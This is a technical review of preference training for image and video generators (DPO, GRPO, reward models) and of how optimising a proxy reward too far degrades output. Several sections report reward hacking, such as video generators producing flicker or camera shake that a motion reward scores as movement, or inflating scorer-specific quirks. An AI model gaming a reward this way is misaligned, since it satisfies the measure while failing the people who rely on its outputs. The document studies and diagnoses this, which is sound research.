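| GDRO | Fixed groups | 87.2% | 29.6 | 85.2% | 68.4 |
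| Flow-GRPO, earlier | Fresh groups | 87.1% | 59.7 | 85.2% | 250.3 |
| Flow-GRPO, later | Fresh groups | 95.4% | 149.1 | 89.3% | 340.0 |

Trained on a fixed set of images generated in advance, GDRO matched the earlier Flow-GRPO results in less training time, although that time may not include generating the images. Flow-GRPO later reached higher scores, but its images lost detail, a sign of reward over-optimisation.

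GDRO's test of group size helps to explain DPO's collapse. With groups of two, training was as unstable as DPO, even though the loss still used the size of the score gap between the two images. Groups of four, six and eight were all stable. So the explicit score helped here largely by making it possible to compare several images at once.

Estimates of the benefit of fresh images vary widely, and the one from Tong and colleagues' experiments is small. Doubling DPO's fixed data brought its T2I-CompBench score to 54.12, compared with 55.07 after a second round of training on newly generated pairs. Both approaches should take about the same computing time, so new images and an updated reference model added about 1 point to a total gain of about 16.

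*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests a larger effect for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five automatic scorers, online DPO's win rate against the original model averaged about 10 points higher than offline DPO's. But the offline images came from an existing dataset, so the two methods' images differed in more than freshness. Supervised training, which teaches the model to copy images rather than compare them, did worse with fresh images. Judged by PickScore, it won 73.4% of comparisons with the dataset's images and only 40.4% with fresh ones, which the researchers had made in a few denoising steps.

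GRPO training can also reuse images from earlier versions of the generator. In *OP-GRPO* (2026), training converged 23% faster when these images made up 5% of the samples. At 25%, it converged faster still but was less stable and sometimes diverged.

In language models, most of GRPO's lead over offline DPO disappears when DPO also trains on fresh outputs. In image models, fresh samples and scores for whole groups both help, and group scores still help when the samples are equally fresh. There are too few video comparisons to estimate either effect. No study measures how much each effect contributes in a way that would apply to every model.

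Training on fresh samples also requires someone or something to judge them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with text, an explicit reward model judged samples better than DPO's implicit reward. A developer without a reward model could send each new batch to annotators, but would have to wait for their labels before every update to the generator.

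## Stress tests: optimising a reward too far

Researchers cannot detect reward over-optimisation from the training score, because the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. They need a second judge, not used in training, to score outputs repeatedly as the generator drifts from the reference model.

### How the true score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first study to measure the effect systematically. Human labels cost too much for so many measurements, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Reward scores have no natural zero, so they shifted each reward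 model's scores to give the starting language model an average of 0.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed

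$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers raises the proxy score but makes the selected answer worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

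Simple random error in the proxy would not produce this fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy then has a true score 1 above average, on average. Selecting harder on the proxy still raises the expected true score, but by half as much as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must be especially large or common among its highest-scoring answers.

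Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the peak, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same drift, measured by KL divergence. PPO drifted much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods have optimised.

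Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true improvement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more drift cannot help. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

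In this model, the limit applies however a method uses the comparisons, so it covers DPO as well as reward models. But the model assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others, so comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas real networks generalise. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak improvement did grow roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, although plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. All of these experiments used explicit proxies.

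### DPO degrades without a reward model

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant that stops separating a pair once the gap reaches a set margin. They ran each method with seven values of beta and saved checkpoints during a single pass through the data. In place of the gold score, they used the win rate of the models' summaries against the dataset's own, as judged by GPT-4.

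For all three methods, the win rate rose with drift and then fell. With weak drift penalties, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data. IPO degraded less than the other two methods, and the 1-billion-parameter model degraded almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the curves well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$.

Length was one of the features that training exaggerated, especially in the weaker models. But correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so the models must also have learned other shortcuts.

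Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the same freedom in the loss that allows likelihood displacement. In their smallest example, annotators disagree about two answers and never compare a third, yet the DPO loss can reach its minimum when the model gives the third answer nearly all the probability.

The study did not train models with PPO on the same pairs, so it cannot show whether DPO degrades sooner or later than reward-based training. It does show that training without a scorer does not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

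Diffusion-DPO has a similar problem. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, longer training made images oversaturated or distorted. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for flow models in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. In theory, DPO only redistributes probability among images the reference model can already make. In practice, it alters the path from noise to image, and raising the model's error on the rejected image can push that path towards images the reference model would almost never produce.

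Their theorem assumes that the reference model's images form a thin surface that an update can leave. But a smooth flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives every image some probability, however tiny, so the drift is better described as a move towards very improbable images. The theorem also applies to any training loss, so it does not show that DPO is unusually prone to drift.

Han and colleagues' remedy, ThermoDPO, keeps the model accurate on winning images. On a synthetic task scored on both preference and closeness to the original data, Flow-DPO scored 0.629 and ThermoDPO scored 0.899. Adding supervised training on the winning images to Flow-DPO raised its score to 0.857, so most of the benefit came from that simpler step.

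### One image model, several target scores

The choice of score can matter as much as how long training continues. In *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) trained SD-Turbo, a one-step image generator, on several scores. Their method, DrPO, generates 24 images for a prompt, pairs them at random and uses the score to pick the winner of each pair. It then moves the generator's outputs towards the features of the winners and away from those of the losers, with a separate pull towards the original model.

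The table shows the results on 424 test prompts. CLIP measures how well an image matches its text, and the aesthetic score ignores the text. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are all designed to predict which image people will prefer overall.

| Trained on | PickScore | CLIP | Aesthetic | ImageReward (×10) | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SD-Turbo) | 21.88 | 26.47 | 6.05 | 5.75 | 35.80 |
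| PickScore | 23.40 | 26.28 | 6.39 | 10.09 | 35.24 |
| CLIP | 21.04 | 28.62 | 5.49 | 3.31 | 36.82 |
| HPS | 21.13 | 27.82 | 5.40 | 5.60 | 39.42 |
| ImageReward | 21.54 | 23.98 | 6.31 | 16.25 | 32.56 |
| CLIP and PickScore | 23.01 | 28.60 | 6.33 | 10.08 | 37.36 |
| Aesthetic and PickScore | 22.78 | 23.61 | 7.43 | 8.51 | 31.38 |
| All three of these | 22.94 | 27.18 | 7.06 | 10.70 | 35.08 |

Each run trained on a single score raised that score the most, which shows only that the training worked. Training on CLIP raised CLIP from 26.47 to 28.62 but lowered PickScore from 21.88 to 21.04. A developer who tracked only CLIP would have thought the model was improving throughout. Training on aesthetics and PickScore together lowered CLIP to 23.61, probably because the aesthetic score does not measure how well an image follows the prompt.

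The three scorers of overall preference are more revealing, because they are meant to measure the same property. Training on HPS lowered PickScore, and training on ImageReward lowered both PickScore and HPSv2. At least part of each gain must therefore come from peculiarities of the scorer used for training rather than from improvement in that shared property.

The table shows that turning scores into winners and losers, as many DPO projects do, leaves the scorer's biases in place. DrPO uses only the ranking, not the size of the scores, and the generator still picked up the biases of whichever scorer did the ranking. The fall in another score does not prove that people would like the images less, since that scorer has its own faults. The table also gives only the end of each run, so it cannot show whether quality peaked earlier.

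### When the second judge misses the damage

Image researchers usually check for over-optimisation with other automatic scores. The DGPO paper, for example, tests the method on four measures that were not used in training. But these scores can miss the same faults as the reward used in training. Jiang and colleagues also trained SD-Turbo with DRaFT, which follows PickScore's gradient directly. DRaFT beat DrPO on PickScore, and on the aesthetic score and ImageReward, neither of which was used in its training. Yet its images tended to contain visible artefacts, and a vision-language model that compared whole images preferred DrPO's.

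A scorer that rates one image at a time also cannot detect when all the images for a prompt have become alike. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports this problem in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Within 30 training steps, ImageReward, used only as a check, rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while a measure of variety fell from 0.302 to 0.179. With further training, ImageReward reached about 1.2 and variety stayed low. Training a model to favour high-scoring images normally reduces variety somewhat, but the score does not show by how much.

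Researchers can measure these faults separately. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) trains on an aesthetic score and also measures human preference, how well images match the prompt and how much they differ from each other. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check for harsh sharpening, irrelevant details and grid patterns. Checking for specific faults works when they are already known, but it could miss new ones.

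### Reward hacking in video

Video gives a generator more ways to raise a score without improving the clip. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, describe models that produce flicker or camera shake because a motion reward counts these as movement. When they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 with DanceGRPO on a fixed combination of three scores, the motion score rose from 0.291 to 0.302 and the text-match score from −1.91 to −1.17, but the visual-quality score fell from 3.45 to 3.41. The combined reward can rise in such a case even though one of the scores falls.

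They also found that scores for the same prompt grew closer together during training. GRPO depends on the differences between these scores, so when they shrink, small errors in the scorer can determine which clips training reinforces. A larger scorer delayed this but did not prevent it.

Their method, TaRoS, adjusts the weight of each score during training according to whether the group's average has passed a threshold and how well the score still separates the clips. With the same three scores, visual quality rose to 3.50, motion to 0.309 and text match to −0.71. On VBench, which was not a training reward, the untrained model scored 79.58, DanceGRPO with VideoAlign 79.46 and TaRoS with VideoAlign 79.84. TaRoS reached 80.56 when Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model, replaced VideoAlign as the scorer. The user study does not show that people see less reward hacking, because its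 65 participants compared TaRoS with the untrained model but not with DanceGRPO.

The threshold relies on absolute scores, since it assumes that the same average score means similar progress on every prompt. Li and colleagues scored 2,000 real stock videos grouped by subject, expecting similar visual quality in each group. The results cast doubt on the assumption for VideoAlign, whose coefficient of variation (the spread divided by the mean) was as high as 56%, compared with 3.4% for the Qwen model. This suggests that VideoAlign favours some subjects, but the comparison is not conclusive, because the coefficient depends on where zero falls on a scorer's scale and would also be low for a scorer that gave almost every video the same mark.

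### A reward with a ceiling

If developers know how high a score needs to be, they can stop rewarding increases beyond that level. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, do this for visual styles such as Japanese anime. They train a scorer on real examples that either have or lack the style, then set the target $T$ at the 75th percentile of its scores for real examples with the style. The generator trains on

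$$B(r)=-\eta\log\!\big(1+e^{(T-r)/\eta}\big)$$

where $r$ is the scorer's output and $\eta$ controls how gradually the reward levels off. If $T$ is 7.5 and $\eta$ is 2, raising a score of 3.5 by a small amount earns 88% of the usual reward. At the target the figure is 50%, and at 11.5 it is 12%.

Aiming for a target score uses absolute scores directly, because a given score has to represent the same strength of style for every prompt, and for both generated and real clips. The scores don't need a meaningful zero, since the target would shift along with them, and they don't need to give accurate choice probabilities. A Bradley-Terry scorer trained only on pairs that share a prompt would not be enough, because the same target could be too demanding for some prompts and too easy for others.

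The comparison between real and generated clips needs checking. In Weng and colleagues' data, real anime had a median score of 7.3, while the untrained generator's attempts at anime had a median of −1.5. The attempts may have been weak, but the scorer was trained only on real footage and may also score clips lower because they are generated. If so, the target would be too high and the ceiling would have little effect.

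Ordinary GRPO can cancel the effect of the ceiling because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. With the settings above, clips that score 10, 11 and 12 receive bounded rewards of −0.50, −0.32 and −0.20, but their advantages are about −1.3, 0.2 and 1.1, nearly the same as without a ceiling. Weng and colleagues therefore divide by a scale shared between groups, which they update only occasionally.

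They tested the upper limit with Flow-GRPO and with VADER, which trains a video generator using the scorer's gradient. A separate pixel-based evaluator, not used in training, measured the strength of the anime style. The VBench column averages scores for consistency, movement and aesthetics. VideoScore2 is a learned scorer of visual quality, match to the text and physical consistency.

| Generator and training | Anime strength | Movement | VBench | VideoScore2 |
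|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 14B, untrained | 59.3 | 0.212 | 0.617 | 3.88 |
| VADER | 69.5 | 0.120 | 0.577 | 3.91 |
| VADER with ceiling | 68.7 | 0.145 | 0.589 | 4.00 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B, untrained | 61.7 | 0.120 | 0.585 | 3.88 |
| Flow-GRPO | 67.2 | 0.145 | 0.589 | 3.95 |
| Flow-GRPO with ceiling | 71.7 | 0.280 | 0.629 | 3.94 |

With VADER, the ceiling slightly improved quality but weakened the style a little. Stopping ordinary VADER earlier might have achieved the same, but the study does not compare the two at equal style strength. With Flow-GRPO, the full method strengthened the style, which one would not expect from a ceiling alone. The full method also rebalanced the denoising steps, and that change accounts for 3.3 of the 4.5 points gained.

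### Remedies for both routes

A drift penalty mainly delays over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift. It therefore acted much like stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty did raise the proxy score at that amount of drift, which made the result look better than it was. In DPO, a larger beta also limits drift.

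DrPO's pull towards the original model had a small effect of this kind. Training on PickScore lowered CLIP from 26.47 to 25.88 without the pull, and to 26.22 with it. The pull made PickScore 0.06 lower.

Mixing scores can help more if the scores make different mistakes. In Jiang and colleagues' table, only the run that combined CLIP and PickScore improved all five measures. It kept almost all of the CLIP gain and about three-quarters of the PickScore gain. Adding the aesthetic score lowered HPSv2 below its starting value, so using more scores is not always safer. With DPO, the developer has to mix the scores when choosing the pairs.

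Another option is to update the reward model with labels on the generator's latest outputs. For DPO, the equivalent is collecting new preference pairs from the current model. Gao and colleagues found that four times as much data substantially improved a proxy reward model, while four passes over the same data did not help. This supports collecting new labels rather than training longer on old ones, but none of these studies updated a reward model during a run, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection of preferences to future work.

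Early stopping works with both DPO and explicit reward models, but the developer has to know when to stop. The training score doesn't show when quality peaks, because it keeps rising afterwards. DPO's training loss and the accuracy of its implicit reward don't help either. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither had much relationship to the win rate.

### What developers can notice during training

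The table compares training against a score with offline DPO that uses no scorer at all.

| Problem | Training against an explicit score | DPO without a scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Large drift from the reference model | Measurable | Measurable |
| Winners becoming less probable | No fixed winners to track | Measurable from the pairs |
| Scores within a group becoming too similar | Visible in the training scores | No scores to track |
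| One quality improving at another's expense | Visible if each has its own score | Requires judging new outputs |
| Outputs for a prompt becoming alike | Requires comparing outputs | Requires comparing outputs |
| A fault that the training score rewards | Requires another judge | Requires judging new outputs |

A fall in the probability of the preferred responses is measurable, but it is not always a useful warning sign. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, summaries improved at first while this probability fell, so a developer who stopped training at the first fall would have stopped too early.

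What the score covers also affects how soon people notice the damage. Han and colleagues point out that a reward for legible text doesn't measure the rest of the picture, so the damage is easy to see beside the correct words. PickScore covers the whole image, and a generator can raise it with polished-looking images, which makes the drift harder to spot.

An explicit score therefore gives the earliest warning when it has separate parts and one of them falls. But a developer who uses DPO can get the same warning by scoring clips from each checkpoint. A scorer used only for monitoring may even give better warnings, because the generator has not been trained to exploit it, though this advantage disappears if the scorer was also used to choose the preference pairs.

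## What developers of image and video models report

Developers preparing a model for release combine several methods, whereas research experiments usually change one thing at a time. In their survey of post-training, Li and colleagues describe a representative sequence of supervised training on selected clips, training on preferences or rewards, and finally distillation, which teaches a faster model to imitate the slower one.

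Explicit rewards are common in technical reports on video models. ByteDance used them for *Seedance 1.0* and *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), the second of which also generates sound. *ContentV* (2025), a video model trained with limited computing power, and *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), which generates video with sound, use them too. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) uses GRPO in the second of its four stages, and *TeleBoost* follows GRPO with DPO. Two reports on image models, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) and *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), also combine DPO with GRPO.

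| Report | Preference training | What the scores or labels cover | Purpose or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seedance 1.0* | Direct maximisation of rewards | Match to text and stable structure, motion, aesthetics | More efficient and effective than DPO, PPO or GRPO |
| *ContentV* | Reward gradients | Learned scores | Shorter clips and no drift penalty, to save computation |
| *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | Large-scale DPO, then small-scale GRPO | People's best and worst images, then a reward model | DPO scales cheaply, GRPO makes finer adjustments |
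| *Ovis-Image Technical Report* | DPO and GRPO | General prompts for DPO, written text for GRPO | Legible text is a known weakness |
| *Seedance 1.5 pro* | Reinforcement learning | Motion, aesthetics, sound | Improve those three qualities |
| *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* | GRPO | Aesthetics, motion, match to text | Make a pretrained model fit for deployment |
| *TeleBoost* | GRPO, then DPO | Measurable qualities, then overall human judgement | Each stage prepares the model for the next |
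| *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* | Reinforcement learning on groups of clips | Eight scores for picture, sound and synchronisation | Apply each score to the picture, the sound or both |

### DPO before GRPO

Qwen-Image's developers say they used DPO for large-scale training because it can learn from images prepared in advance, which takes less computation. They kept GRPO for a smaller final stage.

According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the generator made several images per prompt for DPO, and annotators picked the best and the worst. They could also mark every image as unsatisfactory, which lets a developer drop prompts without a good winner. Other prompts came with a reference image that could serve as the winner. A reference image from a different source than the losers would carry the same risk of confounds as real footage.

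The DPO loss uses the same beta at every noise level, the choice that also worked better in the Kling team's VideoAlign experiments.

Ovis-Image's developers used different prompts for different training methods. For GRPO, they used a small set of prompts for posters, product labels and other images containing Chinese or English text, from short slogans to several lines.

### How ByteDance trained Seedance

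*Seedance 1.0* describes several rounds of training that alternated between improving the generator and improving the reward models. ByteDance found this more stable than updating the reward models continuously, and says it raised the limit on what the training could achieve. The preference data included clips from different stages of the generator's training, which made the reward models more widely applicable. Both practices help the reward models remain useful as the generator changes.

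The developers say that maximising rewards directly beat DPO, PPO and GRPO, but they give no numbers or settings for the comparison, so a reader can't tell how well they tuned the alternatives. They publish curves in which the reward scores rise steadily, but over-optimisation would also produce rising curves.

*Seedance 1.5 pro* also reports a version of the bias towards stillness in finished products, with several leading video models generating slow motion that makes clips look more stable but less expressive. ByteDance responded by rating "vividness" in its tests, which covers action, camera movement, atmosphere and emotion.

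### Why a successful release is weak evidence for a method

Professional evaluators rated the motion in *Seedance 2.0* (2026) at 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.39 for Seedance 1.5. The share of clips scoring at least 3 for motion, which ByteDance counts as usable, rose from 47% to 98%. But Seedance 2.0 also had a new architecture, so these figures can't show how much the preference training contributed.

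Computing time and memory also influence the choice of method. *ContentV* reports that generating one full video typically took tens of minutes. Its developers shortened clips from 125 frames to 29 for reward training and left out the drift penalty to save memory. Training on short clips can't penalise faults that appear only later in a video.

They also report that reward scores rose steadily at one point while the videos showed no significant improvement. Developers rarely publish such failures. A team that abandons DPO after a month has little reason to write about it, so published pipelines probably make every method look more dependable than it is. The choice of method may also depend on which labels a company already has or which code its engineers used for the previous model.

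Launch announcements focus on features. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the announcement of Seedance 2.5, promises 30-second clips, more reference material and more precise editing. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 comparison of four video models, gives October 15 as the date of Kling 4.0's full release. It also reports creators' complaints about faces that change between shots, unconvincing movement and garbled Chinese signs. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) suggests that another major model will be released soon.

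### TeleBoost's three stages

*TeleBoost* describes improving Wan video models in stages that each deal with different faults. Supervised training comes first because an unstable generator makes later scores noisy. This stage teaches the model to follow instructions about camera movement and the order of events, and gives extra weight to clips in which objects or backgrounds lose their shape as the camera moves.

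Much of the physics training happens in this stage too. The developers combined real videos of fluids with simulations, and added a branch to the network that predicts movement between frames. They did this early because most scorers barely penalise physical errors, which suggests that a general reward model may not teach physics. The average motion error was 0.54 pixels on real fluids and 1.54 on simulated ones, but this is thin evidence that the training helped, because the results include no comparable figures for the model before it.

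GRPO then improves what scorers can measure, such as how well the output matches the prompt, picture quality and consistency over time. TeleBoost adds ViPO's weights for visually important regions and a schedule that changes the rewards as the generator improves. When scores conflict, TeleBoost chooses weights that make the combined advantages as small as possible. If a physics score gives two clips advantages of 1 and −1, and a motion score gives them −1 and 1, the advantages cancel and neither clip changes the model.

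Another addition, Bayesian prior-guided optimisation (BPGO), addresses prompts that many different videos could satisfy. It compares each group's scores with those expected from the supervised model and gives less weight to groups whose scores look unreliable. The table compares BPGO with ordinary GRPO. The training reward was VideoCLIP-XL, which measures how well a video matches the text.

| Task | Training | VideoCLIP-XL | Match to text, VideoAlign | Overall, VideoAlign |
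|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video | Wan 2.1 baseline | 2.656 | 1.064 | 0.094 |
| Text to video | GRPO | 2.671 | 0.898 | −0.541 |
| Text to video | BPGO | 2.679 | 1.119 | −0.048 |
| Image to video | Wan 2.2 baseline | 2.673 | 1.063 | −0.762 |
| Image to video | GRPO | 2.071 | 0.231 | −1.893 |
| Image to video | BPGO | 2.686 | 1.059 | −1.049 |

In *TeleBoost*, BPGO raised the training reward but lowered VideoAlign's overall score in both tasks, which suggests over-optimisation. The paper nevertheless presents BPGO as better than the baselines on every measure. BPGO was much safer than ordinary GRPO, which lowered even the reward it was trained on in the image-to-video test. In 100 comparisons, people preferred BPGO's clips 34 times and GRPO's 18 times, and called the rest ties. They did not compare either method's clips with the baseline's.

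DPO comes last and is meant to teach qualities that are hard to score, such as pacing, lighting and emotional tone, and to correct faults that the model acquired during GRPO. The frozen GRPO model serves as the reference, so DPO doesn't pull the generator back towards the supervised version. The developers found that a low beta damaged the picture while a high one left existing faults in place, so they start with a high beta and lower it slightly during training.

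The preference pairs come from several sources. Vision-language models and automatic filters rank new clips from the GRPO model, and human experts judge a smaller set for subtler qualities. As in DF-DPO, the developers also pair good clips as winners with damaged copies as losers. Some copies are frozen, which directly teaches the generator not to produce still video when the prompt calls for movement.

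DPO uses a lot of memory when it has to hold two videos at once. TeleBoost first calculates the weight that the loss gives the pair, then processes the preferred and rejected videos separately, which produces the same update with less memory. It also does most of its DPO training on short or low-resolution clips.

In a human evaluation against the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, excluding ties, TeleBoost won 71% of the overall comparisons, 71% of those on motion and 59% of those on visual quality. About 40% of the motion comparisons were ties, and the published win rates and margins imply that about three-quarters of the visual-quality comparisons were too. These results support the pipeline as a whole. The developers tested several supervised and GRPO components separately, on different versions of Wan, but published no test that removes the DPO stage.

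### WorldReward and obedience to camera commands

An explicit reward's contribution is easier to see when the target property is narrow. *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for video world models, which generate a scene in response to commands such as "move forward" or "turn left". The reward model separately scores whether the view changes as commanded and whether the video looks good.

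WorldReward is a vision-language model that compares two videos made from the same image and commands. It splits them into sections of four actions, chooses a winner or declares a tie for each section, and combines these decisions by voting. Splitting the videos makes a brief wrong turn easier to find than in the full video.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original training labels. GPT-5.5 then inspected the images step by step and revised 42% of the labels or their explanations. Human reviewers confirmed 87% of the revisions they checked. On a separate benchmark of 760 pairs, the trained model's average agreement with people was 68.7% with Gemini's labels alone, 75.9% after GPT-5.5's corrections and 77.3% after human review.

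To train the world model HY-WorldPlay 1.5, Wang and colleagues generated several continuations of the same video and compared every pair. A clip's reward is its average result against the others, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In a group of four, a clip that beats two others and ties with the third scores 0.83. Like CaPO's win rates, this reward only measures how a clip compares with the others.

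The method converts the action and visual rewards into group advantages, $A_i^{\text{act}}$ and $A_i^{\text{vis}}$, and combines them as

$$p_i=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\lambda A_i^{\text{act}}+(1-\lambda)A_i^{\text{vis}}}{c},-1,1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two rewards, $c$ sets the scale, and the clip function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Training pulls the generator towards a clip if $p_i$ is above 0.5 and pushes it away if $p_i$ is below 0.5.

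The table gives results for long videos with combined commands. A separate 3D vision model measured how accurately the camera followed the commands, and the image scorer HPSv3 measured quality. WorldCompass is an earlier set of rewards that combines estimates of camera movement with HPSv3 scores.

| Reward used in training | Commands followed | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.70% | −0.33 |
| Visual quality only | 27.82% | 0.89 |
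| Action only | 52.73% | 0.21 |
| Action and visual quality | 56.40% | 1.02 |
| WorldCompass | 54.82% | 0.73 |

The action reward accounts for most of the improvement in following commands. Adding the visual reward raised the score by another 3.7 points, but some of that gain may reflect easier measurement, since Wang and colleagues point out that camera movement is harder to recognise in a poor-quality video.

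WorldCompass had already achieved nearly all of the gain with the same training method but different rewards. WorldReward's advantage was clearer for visual quality than for following commands. In 600 human judgements, people preferred WorldReward's visual quality 48.9% of the time and WorldCompass's 25.2% of the time. For following commands, the figures were 39.8% and 34.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

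WorldReward agreed with individual human judgements on action 70.3% of the time in this study, compared with 77.6% on its own benchmark. The benchmark used majority votes, which are less noisy than individual judgements, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that training had weakened the reward model. GPT-5.5 agreed with the same judgements about as often, at 69.1%.

The training comparison tested different rewards with the same reinforcement learning method and did not include DPO. A DPO run would be easy to add because WorldReward already produces winners and losers for new clips.

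### Is reinforcement learning uncommon for video?

Li and colleagues say that explicit reinforcement learning, by which they mean PPO-style methods, is relatively uncommon for video because stable, dense rewards are difficult to design. None of the video reports in the table names PPO as its final choice, but they all use explicit rewards.

The survey classifies 22 methods as preference-based, 11 as reinforcement learning and 6 as video reward modelling. The preference-based group includes BPGO and other forms of GRPO, as well as VADER, which trains with a scorer's gradient, so these counts don't show that DPO is twice as common as training with rewards. The survey also describes GRPO as a way to avoid explicit reward modelling by using verifiable scores, but TeleBoost trains with GRPO on learned scorers.

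Stable rewards are hard to design, as the collapse of ordinary GRPO in TeleBoost's image-to-video test shows. Dense rewards are still difficult too. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* uses eight scores, including HPSv3 and VideoAlign for the picture and three measures of synchronisation that affect both picture and sound. It combines them into one advantage for the picture and one for the sound, then applies each to every position in its part of the output, so the feedback covers many qualities but doesn't locate a fault within the clip.
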